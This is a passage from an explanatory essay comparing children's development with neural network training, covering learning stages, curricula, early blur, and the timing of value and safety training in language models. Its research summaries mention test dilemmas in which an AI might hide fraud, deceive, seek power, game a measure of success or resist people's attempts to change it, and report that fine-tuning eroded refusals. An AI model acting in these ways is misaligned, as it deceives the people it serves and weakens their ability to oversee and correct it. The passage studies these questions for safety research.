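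The researchers estimated λ at many checkpoints by sampling nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They smoothed the curve of these estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever it was almost flat. In a language model with about 3 million weights, this method gave five stages.

| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
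| 900 to 6,500 | Starts to use the position of tokens and learns common phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms components that look back to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms components that find an earlier use of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

In the fourth stage, the model gains the ability to complete an unfamiliar name the second time it appears in a text, which a table of common phrases would not allow. Other training runs with different random seeds went through similar stages. These results are good evidence that learning follows an order and includes at least one qualitative change.

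The boundaries are a less reliable guide to when a change begins. The components that produce the new ability in the fourth stage had already begun to work together in the second, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed it. The last stage has a boundary but no known change to go with it. The method also measures the slope against the logarithm of training time, which multiplies the ordinary slope by the step number, so whether a nearly flat stretch counts as a boundary may depend on the time scale. A completely flat stretch would count on any scale.

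Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other models go through the same stages, and they say that researchers have yet to establish a causal link between the coefficient and the changes in the model. Researchers could look for one by removing repeated phrases from the training text, so that copying what came earlier no longer helps. If the copying components never formed but the later boundaries between stages stayed in place, those components could not be the cause of the boundaries.

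None of this depends on a comparison with children. "Stage" here means the interval between two flat stretches of a curve. The definition is clear, but it leaves out Piaget's claim about reorganisation, and a reader who assumes that claim will expect more than the method can show.

### Comparing checkpoints with children

A more direct approach is to test a model throughout training and compare the order in which it learns skills with the order in which children learn the same skills. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles, each with a different random seed. Every 100 steps, they gave each model 96 tests, mostly on grammar. The models ended above chance on 64 of these and tended to learn them in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between models.

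The data on children came from recordings of 54 Hebrew speakers aged between 18 months and almost 6 years. Only three of the models' tests had a close match in these recordings. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". Of the 48 models, 46 learned to match verbs to their subjects in these three sentence types in the same order.

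Evanson and colleagues calculate that this would almost never happen by chance, but their calculation treats the 48 models as independent. All of them have the same design and learned from the same text. Their agreement shows that this kind of model reliably learns the three skills in this order. Three skills have only six possible orders, so a model with a reliable order would have a one-in-six chance of matching the children's order.

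The match is also weaker than it first appears. In a phrase such as "the cat of the ladies", a model can wrongly make the verb agree with the nearer noun. The models never beat chance on relative-clause sentences with a misleading noun of this kind, so they had learned a shortcut rather than the structure. The order of learning also depends on when a skill counts as learned. The comparison with children used the point at which accuracy passed 55 per cent. When the researchers instead used the point at which a model reached 90 per cent of its own final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned.

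The models learned the skills side by side, at different speeds. In each group of tests, early, middle and late, 95 per cent began to improve within the first 300 steps. This is compatible with a fixed order but not with a sequence of separate stages. Recordings of children are too sparse to show whether children learn this way too.

Later work has made such comparisons routine. The BabyLM challenge, first held in 2023, is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. In its third round, the organisers asked entrants to submit checkpoints as well as finished models. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that scores on grammatical sentence pairs rose throughout training. Scores on forming the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. In one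 track, scores on following which objects are in which box started high, fell, and rose again. Another test correlates when children learn particular words with when a model learns them.

Charpentier and colleagues raise the possibility that the late improvement on invented verbs marks a move from memorising to generalising. They also cite evidence that the copying components in Hoogland's fourth stage usually need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to form, while the challenge allows at most 100 million different words. A model trained on only as much text as a child gets may therefore never reach a stage that larger models all go through.

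Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, object that even a close match between learning curves is only correlational and cannot establish a shared mechanism of change. They propose altering the training, the order of the data or the design of the model, and checking whether the learning curve changes as a theory predicts.

This can be applied to the three grammar skills. Evanson and colleagues mention that relative clauses may come last because they are rare or because they are complex. A researcher could train a model on text in which relative clauses are more common than questions. If the model then learned relative clauses first, frequency would be the main cause in the model. The researcher could then check whether children who hear unusually many relative clauses produce them early. Without an experiment of this kind, a similar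 order in children and models is at most a resemblance in pattern.

### The dispute over starting small

Experimenters can also impose an order of learning on a network to see whether it helps. Jeffrey Elman (1993), in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*, argued for "the importance of starting small." He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. Such a network reads one word at a time and carries forward a record of earlier words. Some sentences contained relative clauses, so the network might have to match a verb to a noun several words back.

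Elman's network failed when it received the full language from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually raised the share of complex ones. It also learned the full language when he limited its memory instead, erasing it every three or four words at first and then at longer intervals. Elman suggested that a network which meets complicated sentences too early settles on poor solutions and can't easily leave them. Restricting the input or the memory confines it at first to basic patterns it can build on. This supported Newport's proposal about children's limited memory.

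Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the benefit of starting small. In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, they trained similar networks on similar languages and found that starting with the full language worked at least as well. When they made the languages more like English by adding restrictions of meaning, such as which animals can bark, starting small did harm. The advantage of starting with the full language grew as they added more of these restrictions. The restrictions gave the network extra clues about which noun belonged to a distant verb, and starting with only simple sentences deprived it of those clues.

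They suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full language because its starting weights were so small. The formula from Saxe and colleagues makes this plausible, although it describes a simpler kind of network. A network with very small starting weights trains for a long time before it visibly improves, and an experimenter who stops too early will conclude that it cannot learn the task.

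Rohde and Plaut also argued that a recurrent network learns short-range patterns before long-range ones on its own. More recent studies support this. Hoogland's model learned pairs of tokens first, then phrases, then copying over longer distances, although it received ordinary text throughout. If a network already learns the easy parts of its data first, sorting the data from easy to hard may add little.

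### Curricula in the BabyLM challenge

Engineers call a planned order of training data a curriculum. Many teams have tested curricula in the BabyLM challenge under the same data limits, which are 10 million or 100 million words in the main tracks.

In the first round, 13 teams tried some kind of curriculum, which was the most common approach. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most found no consistent improvement, though one did well. Comparing a team's model with its own baseline is more informative than comparing scores across the competition, since teams differ in much besides the order of their data. *CLIMB* (2023), by one of the teams, tested a vocabulary that grew during training, an easy-to-hard order of sentences, and a training task that started with broad word classes. None consistently beat the team's own model without a curriculum, although some produced small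 gains on particular tests. Careful choices of model design and training settings helped much more.

Curricula were again the most popular approach in the third round, and the best entries again changed something else, such as the training task or the architecture. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, conclude that ordering data by hand does not reliably help. Teams had sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure, among other measures. Methods that order text using the model's own behaviour, for example by how much each piece influences the model's predictions, have had a substantial effect on learning, but these methods may not correspond to anything in a child's life.

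In the third round, the entry that won the 10-million-word track for language tasks even favoured harder words in training. It trained a model to fill in hidden words, and hid a word less often if the model predicted it easily. Its training data contained no speech directed at children.

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which reports on a related competition for Chinese, describes an entry that limited training sequences to a length of 32, then 64, then 128, before using full-length text. The entry averaged 60.99 on language understanding, compared with 59.70 for a similar model without the curriculum. Short sequences restrict how far back a model can look, much as erasing the memory did in Elman's work. The standard BabyLM baseline also uses short sequences for the first 60 per cent of training. The gain of 1.3 points in one comparison is modest support for "starting small" by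 limiting the model's view of the text, but not for starting with simple sentences. Mita and colleagues' growing memory is consistent with this, since it helped a small model with some kinds of grammar and hurt it with others.

The fourth round of BabyLM is taking place in 2026. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report by one of its entrants, it covers English, Dutch and Chinese, and again requires checkpoints. The checkpoints should make it easier to see whether a curriculum changes the course of learning even when the final score stays the same.

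These results don't show that order is unimportant for children, because children hear the sequence once, while the models usually go through their text several times. Still, the evidence that order matters for children is weak. The sentences they hear become more complex as they grow, but this doesn't establish that they would learn less from another order. The analogy therefore lacks what Bartha calls a prior association.

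A fair test would use the same text in three orders (easy to hard, hard to easy, and shuffled), with the same learning-rate schedule and several seeds for each. A developer who wanted to place any text early, including text about values, would need the same controls.

### When early blur helps

Elman's argument has a counterpart in vision. Newborns see very poorly, and their sight sharpens over months. Children born with cataracts miss this blurred start if surgeons remove the cataracts late, because their eyes have matured by then. They often have trouble later with the arrangement of features in a face. In *Potential Downside of High Initial Visual Acuity*, Lukas Vogelsang, Pawan Sinha and colleagues (2018) proposed that this happens because the children's first sight was too sharp, rather than because they missed a critical period for faces, which is the usual explanation.

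They tested this by training an image network to recognise faces from sharp pictures, from blurred ones, and from sequences of the two. Networks that started with blurred pictures performed better across a range of sharpness. They also developed filters that combined information from larger areas of the picture, which should help in recognising how the parts of a face are arranged.

This seems to contradict the finding that early blur does lasting harm. Duration may explain part of the difference, since the networks in Achille and colleagues' experiments recovered if the blur ended early enough. But it can't explain all of it. Blur did lasting damage to those networks when it took up about a quarter of training, whereas in the later experiments by Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha it took up half and still brought an overall benefit.

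The task probably matters too. Blur leaves the layout of a large face visible, but the pictures in Achille and colleagues' experiments were tiny even before they were blurred. A network that has to tell a cat from a dog at that size has little layout to rely on and may need all the detail in the picture.

The choice of test pictures, sharp only or sharp and blurred, could explain much of the rest. With invented figures, the same network can come out ahead or behind:

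| Training | Accuracy on sharp pictures | Accuracy on blurred pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Blurred, then sharp | 86% | 60% | 73% |

Early blur caused a four-point loss in the first column and an eight-point gain in the last. In both lines of work, early blur left the network with coarser filters, which hurt performance on one test and help it on another. Whether early blur counts as a deficit therefore depends on what the network is for.

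A researcher could separate the three explanations by training one type of network on both small objects and large faces, varying the length of the blur, holding the learning rate constant, and reporting results on sharp and blurred tests separately. Including pictures that start sharp and become blurred would also help, since a network may do well on whatever it saw last.

Early blur is also a poor example of an easy-to-hard order, because a blurred face contains less information than a sharp one but is harder to recognise. Elman's short memory similarly made the network's input smaller without making each prediction easier. Starting small is therefore different from starting easy, and the BabyLM teams who sorted sentences by difficulty were mostly testing the latter.

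### Which concepts carry over

The order of acquisition carries over best. Children and layered networks both learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and Saxe and colleagues' theory gives a plausible shared cause that researchers could test by changing the data. For grammar, the evidence of similarity comes from three skills and one type of model, so it is only a promising lead.

Piaget's sense of "stage" does not carry over to neural networks. Networks can acquire abilities suddenly and in a repeatable order, but none of these studies shows a network reorganising what it has learned across many tasks at once. Researchers can still call a part of training a "stage" if they say how they found its boundaries. "Phase" would also work as a label and has fewer associations.

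The easy-to-hard order carries over to neural networks mainly as a label for a training schedule. It is uncertain whether this order helps children, and it does not reliably help language models. There is better evidence that networks benefit from training on blurred images first, but it is still a hypothesis that the lack of a blurred start explains why children treated for cataracts struggle with faces.

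## Using the analogy to decide when a model is taught values

Developers usually teach a language model its values mainly in post-training, when it already has most of its knowledge and skills. If language models have a critical period for values, it may be over before this teaching starts. Several research groups have trained models to test whether starting earlier works better.

### Model raising

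In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose raising a model somewhat like a child, whose values develop along with its knowledge. The article appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in February 2026. They think that values added in post-training are superficial, which would explain why users can talk a model out of them and why even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens them.

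Their five proposals all change the training text. The last column of the table shows what each amounts to without any claim about experience.

| Proposal | Example | Without claims about experience |
|---|---|---|
| First-person perspective | *Moby Dick* becomes a book that an "I" is reading today | One narrator throughout the text |
| Lived experience | A kind grandfather explains forestry and why it needs care | Facts that come with value judgements |
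| Social interaction | The "I" talks with teachers, friends and relatives | Dialogues with one recurring speaker |
| Scaffolded order | Definitions of honesty come first, dilemmas in medicine and law later | An easy-to-hard curriculum |
| Early commitment to values | The text reflects chosen values from the first token | Value-laden text from the start |

All five pass the deletion test as instructions for preparing data, though "lived experience" greatly overstates what the data contains. The fourth has little support, because curricula have had mixed results in language models. Only the fifth depends on timing. Aydin and colleagues write that by post-training "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed", where alignment means making a model act on human values.

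They hedge the claim with "may", and they ran no experiment on timing. To support the sentence, they cite a paper by Wolf and colleagues on the fundamental limits of alignment. They cite no research on children, so the argument lacks what Bartha calls a prior association. Supplying one would require evidence that children who learn values late cannot catch up. The kitten experiments do not show this, because they concern sight.

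In a footnote, Aydin and colleagues warn against relying too much on intuitions that treat a model like a person, but add that people are the only example we have of aligning a general intelligence. That is a fair reason to look at upbringing for ideas, but it does not tell us which parts of an upbringing instill values, or whether they would have the same effect in a network. Aydin and colleagues also leave open whether the persistent "I" would be a real person or a stable simulation, and say that the difference does not matter for practical purposes. An engineer can accept this and still test all five proposals. They concede that early alignment may not be enough by itself.

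Aydin and colleagues address the objection that nobody knows how to write human values down exactly. They reply that a model might absorb these values from suitable text, as children become decent people without being able to recite the rules. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, want some of the rules written down because model raising gives no way to inspect the values it conveys. They express selected values as properties that a program can check, and give each a priority. They demonstrate this with a short program that compares two possible actions, starting with the highest priority on which the actions differ.

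Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, which violates a property with priority 100. Lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program selects the lie, although nobody has written a rule about when lying is allowed. If two actions violate the same properties, it reports that it cannot choose. Somebody else has to describe each action to it correctly, as Drechsler and Plump acknowledge.

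They trace the idea of raising a machine to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers build a child-like machine and educate it. They also say that AI need not imitate children literally. Their program does not train a language model, so it provides no evidence about when to teach a model values.

### The same reflections, early or late

Three of the five people who proposed model raising also worked on a direct test of it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, privacy and harm. They had an existing language model comment on about a tenth of their training documents as an assistant with these values would. The comments, which they call reflections, average 53 tokens. About half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier flagged as harmful, and the rest from ordinary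 ones.

Some models received reflections throughout pretraining, some received the same reflections only in the final stage, some received them at both times, and some received none. Every model then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the reflections. The researchers ran this comparison on models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and again on models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens.

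| Test | Early advantage over late, smaller setting | Early advantage over late, larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |
| All questions about the constitution | Clear advantage | About the same advantage |
| Resisting harmful requests | None | None |

In one dilemma, an AI system finds faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The researchers recorded which option each model gave the higher probability, so the test measures a preference between two written answers, not what a model would do with real tools.

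On these dilemmas, late reflections did not help in the larger setting. Models with early reflections beat models with late ones by 19 points and models with none by 18. For resisting harmful requests, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. The best time to teach values may therefore differ from the best time to teach refusals, much as a kitten's critical period for direction of movement differs from its critical period for the balance between the eyes.

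The early advantage was largest for deception, power-seeking, breaches of privacy, and gaming a measure of success. It did not extend to dilemmas about whether an AI system should resist people's attempts to change it, where the model with no reflections made the fewest risky choices.

### Other differences between early and late

The early and late models were also trained on the reflections at different learning rates. The rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, then fell steadily to zero in the final stage. It averaged about 95 per cent of its peak for reflections spread evenly through the whole run, but 50 per cent for those in the final stage, the last few of which had almost no effect on the weights. In image networks, Pawlak found that a low learning rate explained most of the lasting damage from blur.

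Other differences favoured the late model. Its final stage trained it to predict only reflections, whereas reflections made up only about half a per cent of the early model's text. That stage also had nearly three times as many steps as the ordinary stage it replaced. The net effect of these differences is hard to determine.

The models with reflections in both places went through exactly the same final stage as the late models. Minder and colleagues tested the larger ones before post-training and found that this stage cut risky choices from 67.1 to 56.9 per cent in the model that had already been trained on reflections, but had little effect in the model that had not. A low learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, since the same rates produced a substantial change in one of the two models.

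This result could mean that a critical period has closed, but it could also mean that the model lacks a foundation. Late reflections may refine values that a model has already begun to learn but do little for a model that hasn't begun. A model without this foundation might still acquire it if the late teaching lasted longer.

In this experiment, the models that started receiving reflections early also kept receiving them until the end of pretraining, alongside every sort of document. Their advantage could come from that variety rather than from the early start. The researchers could separate the two by comparing models that receive all the reflections in the first fifth of training with models that receive them throughout.

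The confidence intervals in the study cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. A different random seed would probably not remove the 19-point gap, but the four-point gap in the smaller setting could easily be noise. The claim that the advantage grows with the amount of pretraining rests on these two settings, which also differ in model size.

### What post-training added

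Most of the early model's advantage appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the larger early model answered 52.1 per cent of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 49.3 per cent for the model without reflections, a difference that chance could explain. After post-training, the scores were 66.7 and 55.2 per cent. The researchers asked the questions differently at the two stages, so only the gaps between the models can be compared across stages. An experimenter who tested the models only at the end of pretraining would have concluded that early reflections hardly matter.

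The early advantage on risky choices also depended on the kind of post-training. It did not appear when the researchers used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead of answers in the voice of the reflections. They call the necessary match in voice "persona binding" because it connects the assistant to a character the model learned in pretraining.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. If they are right, pretraining is close to being a critical period for values. Their best evidence is that raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 per cent made the models better at resisting harmful requests but barely changed the results on dilemmas or the constitution.

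This was a small attempt at repair. The whole post-training set contained fewer than 80 million tokens of answers for the model to learn, compared with 2.7 billion tokens of reflections, and its safety examples dealt with harmful requests rather than dilemmas. If a treatment this short and aimed at a different symptom failed to restore a kitten's sight, an eye doctor would not conclude that the damage was permanent. The experiment shows that a modest amount of extra safety training does not replace early reflections, which is useful to know but much weaker than showing that later training cannot replace them.

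The researchers also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them then did worse on the value tests, though the early models still scored better than the others. Every model also became much less resistant to harmful requests. On one set of direct requests, the success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples prevented most of the loss. Early reflections had some lasting effect on the models' values, but they did not clearly help the models keep refusing harmful requests.

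### Different starting points

A comparison with human learning can also support waiting to teach a model values. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, note that people often learn language and arithmetic before they deal with harmful or controversial subjects such as wars. Aydin and colleagues use upbringing to argue for teaching values from the first token. Both descriptions of childhood are plausible, so researchers can use the analogy to find starting points to test, but not to choose between them.

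Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, and tags that mark harmful text. They introduced this data at the start, after 20 per cent of training, or after 60 per cent, and used only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model on only safe text throughout.

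SafeBeam uses the tags to generate text cautiously. It drops possible continuations when the model predicts that a harm tag is likely to come next.

| Test | Best starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, before post-training | 20 or 60 per cent |
| Ordinary generation, after post-training | 20 or 60 per cent |
| Ordinary generation, after further training on mathematics | About 20 per cent |
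| SafeBeam, at each of these three stages | The beginning |
| SafeBeam, against specially optimised attacks | 20 or 60 per cent |
| Telling safe from harmful text by the model's internal activity | The beginning |

If we treat missing safety data as the deficit, a start at 20 per cent means the deficit covers the first fifth of training. Under ordinary generation, this did no lasting harm and the models usually came out safer, which counts against an early critical period for that measure. SafeBeam probably gains from an early start because it depends on the model linking the tag reliably to harmful text, and a longer run gives the model more practice at this.

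The amount of safety training changed along with the starting point. A model given safety data from the beginning had it in its mixture for all 600 billion tokens, one given it from 20 per cent of the way through had it for 480 billion, and one given it from 60 per cent had it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because more safety data did not always make models safer. That does not follow. A middling amount of safety data could be best no matter when training introduces it, since too little may fail to teach safe behaviour and too much may crowd out other text.

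### Whether later training can catch up

The closest thing to a proper catch-up test concerns specialist knowledge. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), working with the company DatologyAI, trained models on collections of written music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each with about 300 million tokens. Some models were trained on a collection repeatedly during pretraining, where it made up 1 to 5 per cent of the text, and again in fine-tuning. Others were trained on it only in fine-tuning.

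The researchers let fine-tuning repeat the collection as long as this improved performance on unseen examples from the same field, and they searched for the best learning rate for each model. These precautions address the usual objections that models exposed late had too little training or used learning steps that were too small. Early exposure still lowered the final loss by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry.

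The late models stopped improving because they had begun to memorise the collection, usually after about five passes. Fresh examples might have let them continue, just as more data prevented lasting harm in Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks. Additional general pretraining also made up the difference. For music, the late model with 200 billion tokens of pretraining equalled an early model with about 114 billion, so starting early was more efficient but was not necessary to reach that level.

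Baek and colleagues mixed general text into fine-tuning, which slowed memorisation but did not close the gap. However, general text made up only 10 or 20 per cent of their mixture, compared with at least 95 per cent in the early models. A late phase with the same mixture as the early models would show whether those models gained from the timing or the dilution.

One of the paper's experiments used a smaller music collection of 30 million tokens. Adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of training, as 1 per cent of the data, worked better than including it from the beginning. This held even against the most diluted early version, which gave the model the same number of passes through the music, about seven. These results show that the abstract's advice to include specialist data as early as possible is too simple.

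A model taught something late may also catch up on one measure but not another. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models on web text, then on music, then on a set of instruction tasks. After the second stage, models that had seen some music during the first stage were about as good at music as models that had not. A difference appeared only after the third stage, when the models with early exposure had often kept much more of that ability.

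Safety training may also last better when it starts early. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught models to stop and judge whether text was safe. Further fine-tuning quickly erased this habit when the models learned it only in post-training, but it lasted better when they learned it in both pretraining and post-training. The models trained in both stages also had more practice, so we can't tell whether the earlier start or the extra training made the difference.

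Tice, Radmard and colleagues found much less need for an early start in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They added text about AI systems behaving well, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. After post-training, models that received the text throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for models that received it only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. Before post-training, the late additions had the larger effect. They conclude that late additions may provide most of the benefit.

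This is hard to reconcile with the dilemma results in Minder and colleagues' study, where late reflections had no effect. The two groups used different text, tests and training schedules. It would help to train models on each group's text using the other's schedule, then give every model both sets of tests.

### An experiment that could find a critical period

These studies give good evidence that timing affects what a language model learns, but none establishes a critical period for values. They don't compare an early gap in teaching with an equally long late one, or thoroughly test whether more teaching of the same kind can make up for the early gap.

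Sam and colleagues could test whether the timing of a gap in safety data matters by adding one kind of run to their design. They already have models that missed safety data for the first 20 per cent of training. They could train another with safety data from the beginning, remove it between 60 and 80 per cent, and then restore it. Both models would get the same amount of safety data. The learning rate would have to stay constant until both gaps were over. If the early gap did lasting harm and the late one did not, the pattern would match the kitten's.

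To test whether late teaching can repair the gap, researchers could take a model that missed early teaching and train it on fresh value text until its scores stop rising, trying several learning rates. The early-taught model should get the same extra training. Testing only one amount of late teaching is not enough. Suppose a model scores 50 with no value text and 80 with 3 billion tokens of it from the start. If the same amount given late leaves the model below 80, more late teaching might still close the gap.

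| Value text given late | Score if late learning is only slower | Score if the window has closed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 6 billion tokens | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| 12 billion tokens | 78.1 | 68.0 |

The two possibilities look identical in the first row, and a comparison of equal amounts fills in only that row. In the middle column, the late learner is catching up, so pretraining would be a sensitive period for values. In the last column, it has stopped well short of catching up. If no learning rate or kind of value text changed that, "critical period" would be the right term.

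Researchers should repeat the tests after some harmless fine-tuning, because Feng and colleagues found differences that appeared only after that step. They should also report values and refusals separately and run each condition with several seeds. Pretraining runs are expensive, so it makes sense to start with small models. But the effect on dilemmas was barely visible in Minder and colleagues' smaller setting, so a negative result in small models would be weak evidence about larger ones.

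### A citation that points the other way

Minder and colleagues write that timing effects in language models might resemble critical periods in vision, and cite two papers. Only the first, Achille and colleagues' study of blurred pictures, fits the comparison. In the second, Constantinescu and colleagues studied language acquisition, as the title in Minder and colleagues' reference list shows, and found no critical period under ordinary training.

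Only one of the two cited studies, the one on vision, supports the comparison. The other is about language and counts against it, but a reader who trusts the sentence will think that both are vision studies that support the comparison. The language study is also much closer to the citing paper, since both involved training language models on text. An accurate sentence would have said that the effects might resemble the critical period in image networks, although language models learning a second language have not shown one.

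The same passage cites Sam and colleagues for the claim that earlier safety interventions make models more robust, but in that study the best starting point depended on the test. Neither slip affects Minder and colleagues' experiments. But a phrase like "critical period" makes such slips easy, because papers that use it can look as if they agree. Before relying on such a citation, a reader should check what kind of network the study used, what it withheld or degraded, and whether it found the effect.

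### Choosing a schedule without a settled answer

A developer who has to decide now when to teach a model values can do so without knowing whether a critical period exists. In Minder and colleagues' larger setting, reflections throughout pretraining and again at the end gave good results on values and on harmful requests, so this is a reasonable default for similar models. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 hours of processor time, roughly twice as much as pretraining the 3-billion-weight model. The time needed to write them depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model that learns from it, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model.

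The main risk is teaching the wrong values. If early lessons are hard to undo, mistakes in the constitution will be too. Aydin and colleagues accept that a raised model might not adapt easily to very different goals, and they partly see this as an advantage. The model without reflections did best on the dilemmas about resisting change, which is a reason to be more careful.

Some evidence suggests that a model can retain early lessons that post-training leaves out. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model given reflections early still cited that article about a fifth as often as before. The model without reflections never cited it. They did not test what happens when post-training contradicts an early lesson. Before deciding to teach values early, a developer could reverse one article after pretraining and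 measure how much training the model needs to follow the new version.

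## Stating how a network differs from a child

A write-up should state a difference between a network and a child if that difference would change what a reader infers, and should state it beside the claim it limits. Authors therefore have to work through their claims one at a time. Nobody can list every difference, and a long list would hide the few that matter.

### Training time and age

A network's weights don't change if an engineer pauses training for a month, whereas a kitten that spends a month in the dark still ages, and its cortex changes. Training time is a count of steps, and the setting most like ageing, the learning rate, follows a schedule that an engineer chose.

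This difference rules out any claim about a particular age, because 60 epochs do not correspond to a number of weeks or years. It also weakens a claim of shared cause unless the researcher has tried other schedules. The researcher can still make a claim about order, for example that early blur did more harm than equally long late blur under a stated schedule.

Children and models also speed up differently. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. His model of their progress amounts to

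log-odds of saying a word = *c* + κ × log(age)

where *c* depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, an hour of hearing language counts for the same at any age. If it is higher, later hours count for more. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Suppose a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying a word at 18 months. By 24 months, the chance would be about 13 per cent if κ were 1, but 70 per cent if it were 10.6.

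Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found no acceleration in their learning. An author who matches the first half of a model's training to the first half of childhood is therefore comparing a model that learns at a rate that does not increase with a child whose learning speeds up.

Frank's data cannot show how much of the acceleration comes from maturation and how much from children learning how to learn. His comparison also needs a rule that connects the probability a model assigns to a word with whether a child says it. Shah and colleagues call this rule a linking hypothesis and warn that a match that is strong under one rule may be weak under another, so authors should state the rule along with the result.

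In an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method that starts with large random jumps and settles into small adjustments. She means that young children try out unlikely ideas. A falling learning rate looks similar, but the high rate early in training only makes a network take larger steps in response to its errors.

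### How much language, and what kind

The table compares how much language people and models receive. A token is on average a little less than a word. The sources are Frank, the BabyLM organisers, Constantinescu and colleagues, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025).

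| Learner | Language received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Child, each month | 100,000 to 1 million words | Frank |
| Child by age 3 | At most about 30 to 40 million words | Frank |
| Child by age 12 | 24 to 84 million words | *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* |
| Person of college age | About 350 million words | *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* |
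| GPT-2 in the second-language experiments | About 600 million tokens of each language | Constantinescu and colleagues |
| Pythia, a research model | About 300 billion tokens | *Reading Without a Reader* |
| LLaMA-3.2-3b, a small model from Meta | About 9 trillion tokens | *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* |

The estimates for people are hard to reconcile. Someone who had heard 84 million words by age 12 would need to take in the other 266 million in about eight years, at nearly five times the earlier rate. But whichever estimate is right, large models are trained on far more language than people receive. At 30,000 words a day, a child would need more than 800,000 years to hear as much language as LLaMA-3.2-3b was trained on.

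A model trained on this much text cannot show what a child could learn from the amount of language a child hears. The difference also limits the second-language experiments, though not in only one direction. The BabyLM organisers estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, 600 million tokens would take about 65 to 230 years to hear, and the models went through them six times, so switching languages after that does not represent moving abroad at 7 or 17.

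The result is still evidence against the claim that experience uses up plasticity in every successful learner, since more experience should have used up more of it. But the models were also trained on 600 million tokens of the second language, far more than most immigrants ever hear. With much less of that language, they might have shown a disadvantage from starting late.

A network and a child also learn from different kinds of data. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* warns that comparing tokens with heard words may mislead, because people encounter language in a rich setting while the models get only text. *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own comparison as illustrative for a similar reason.

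*Baby Scale* (2026) removes most of the difference in the amount of data by training models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. A transcript of "look at that" leaves out the dog the child was looking at, which might explain the smaller improvement. However, the models trained on synthetic text also had only text, so the cause could instead be what the transcripts covered. An author who reports that a model learned few meanings from transcripts should mention that the child had much more than a transcript to learn from.

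### Exploration and care

In pretraining, a network receives whatever batch the training program selects, while a child can look elsewhere, pick something up or ask a question. In the interview, Gopnik describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the spoon on the side, picks the avocado up and turns it over, and eats very little.

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Allen, Gopnik and colleagues argue that children look for actions with predictable effects and try a wide variety of them. A child who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use a stick to reach a toy.

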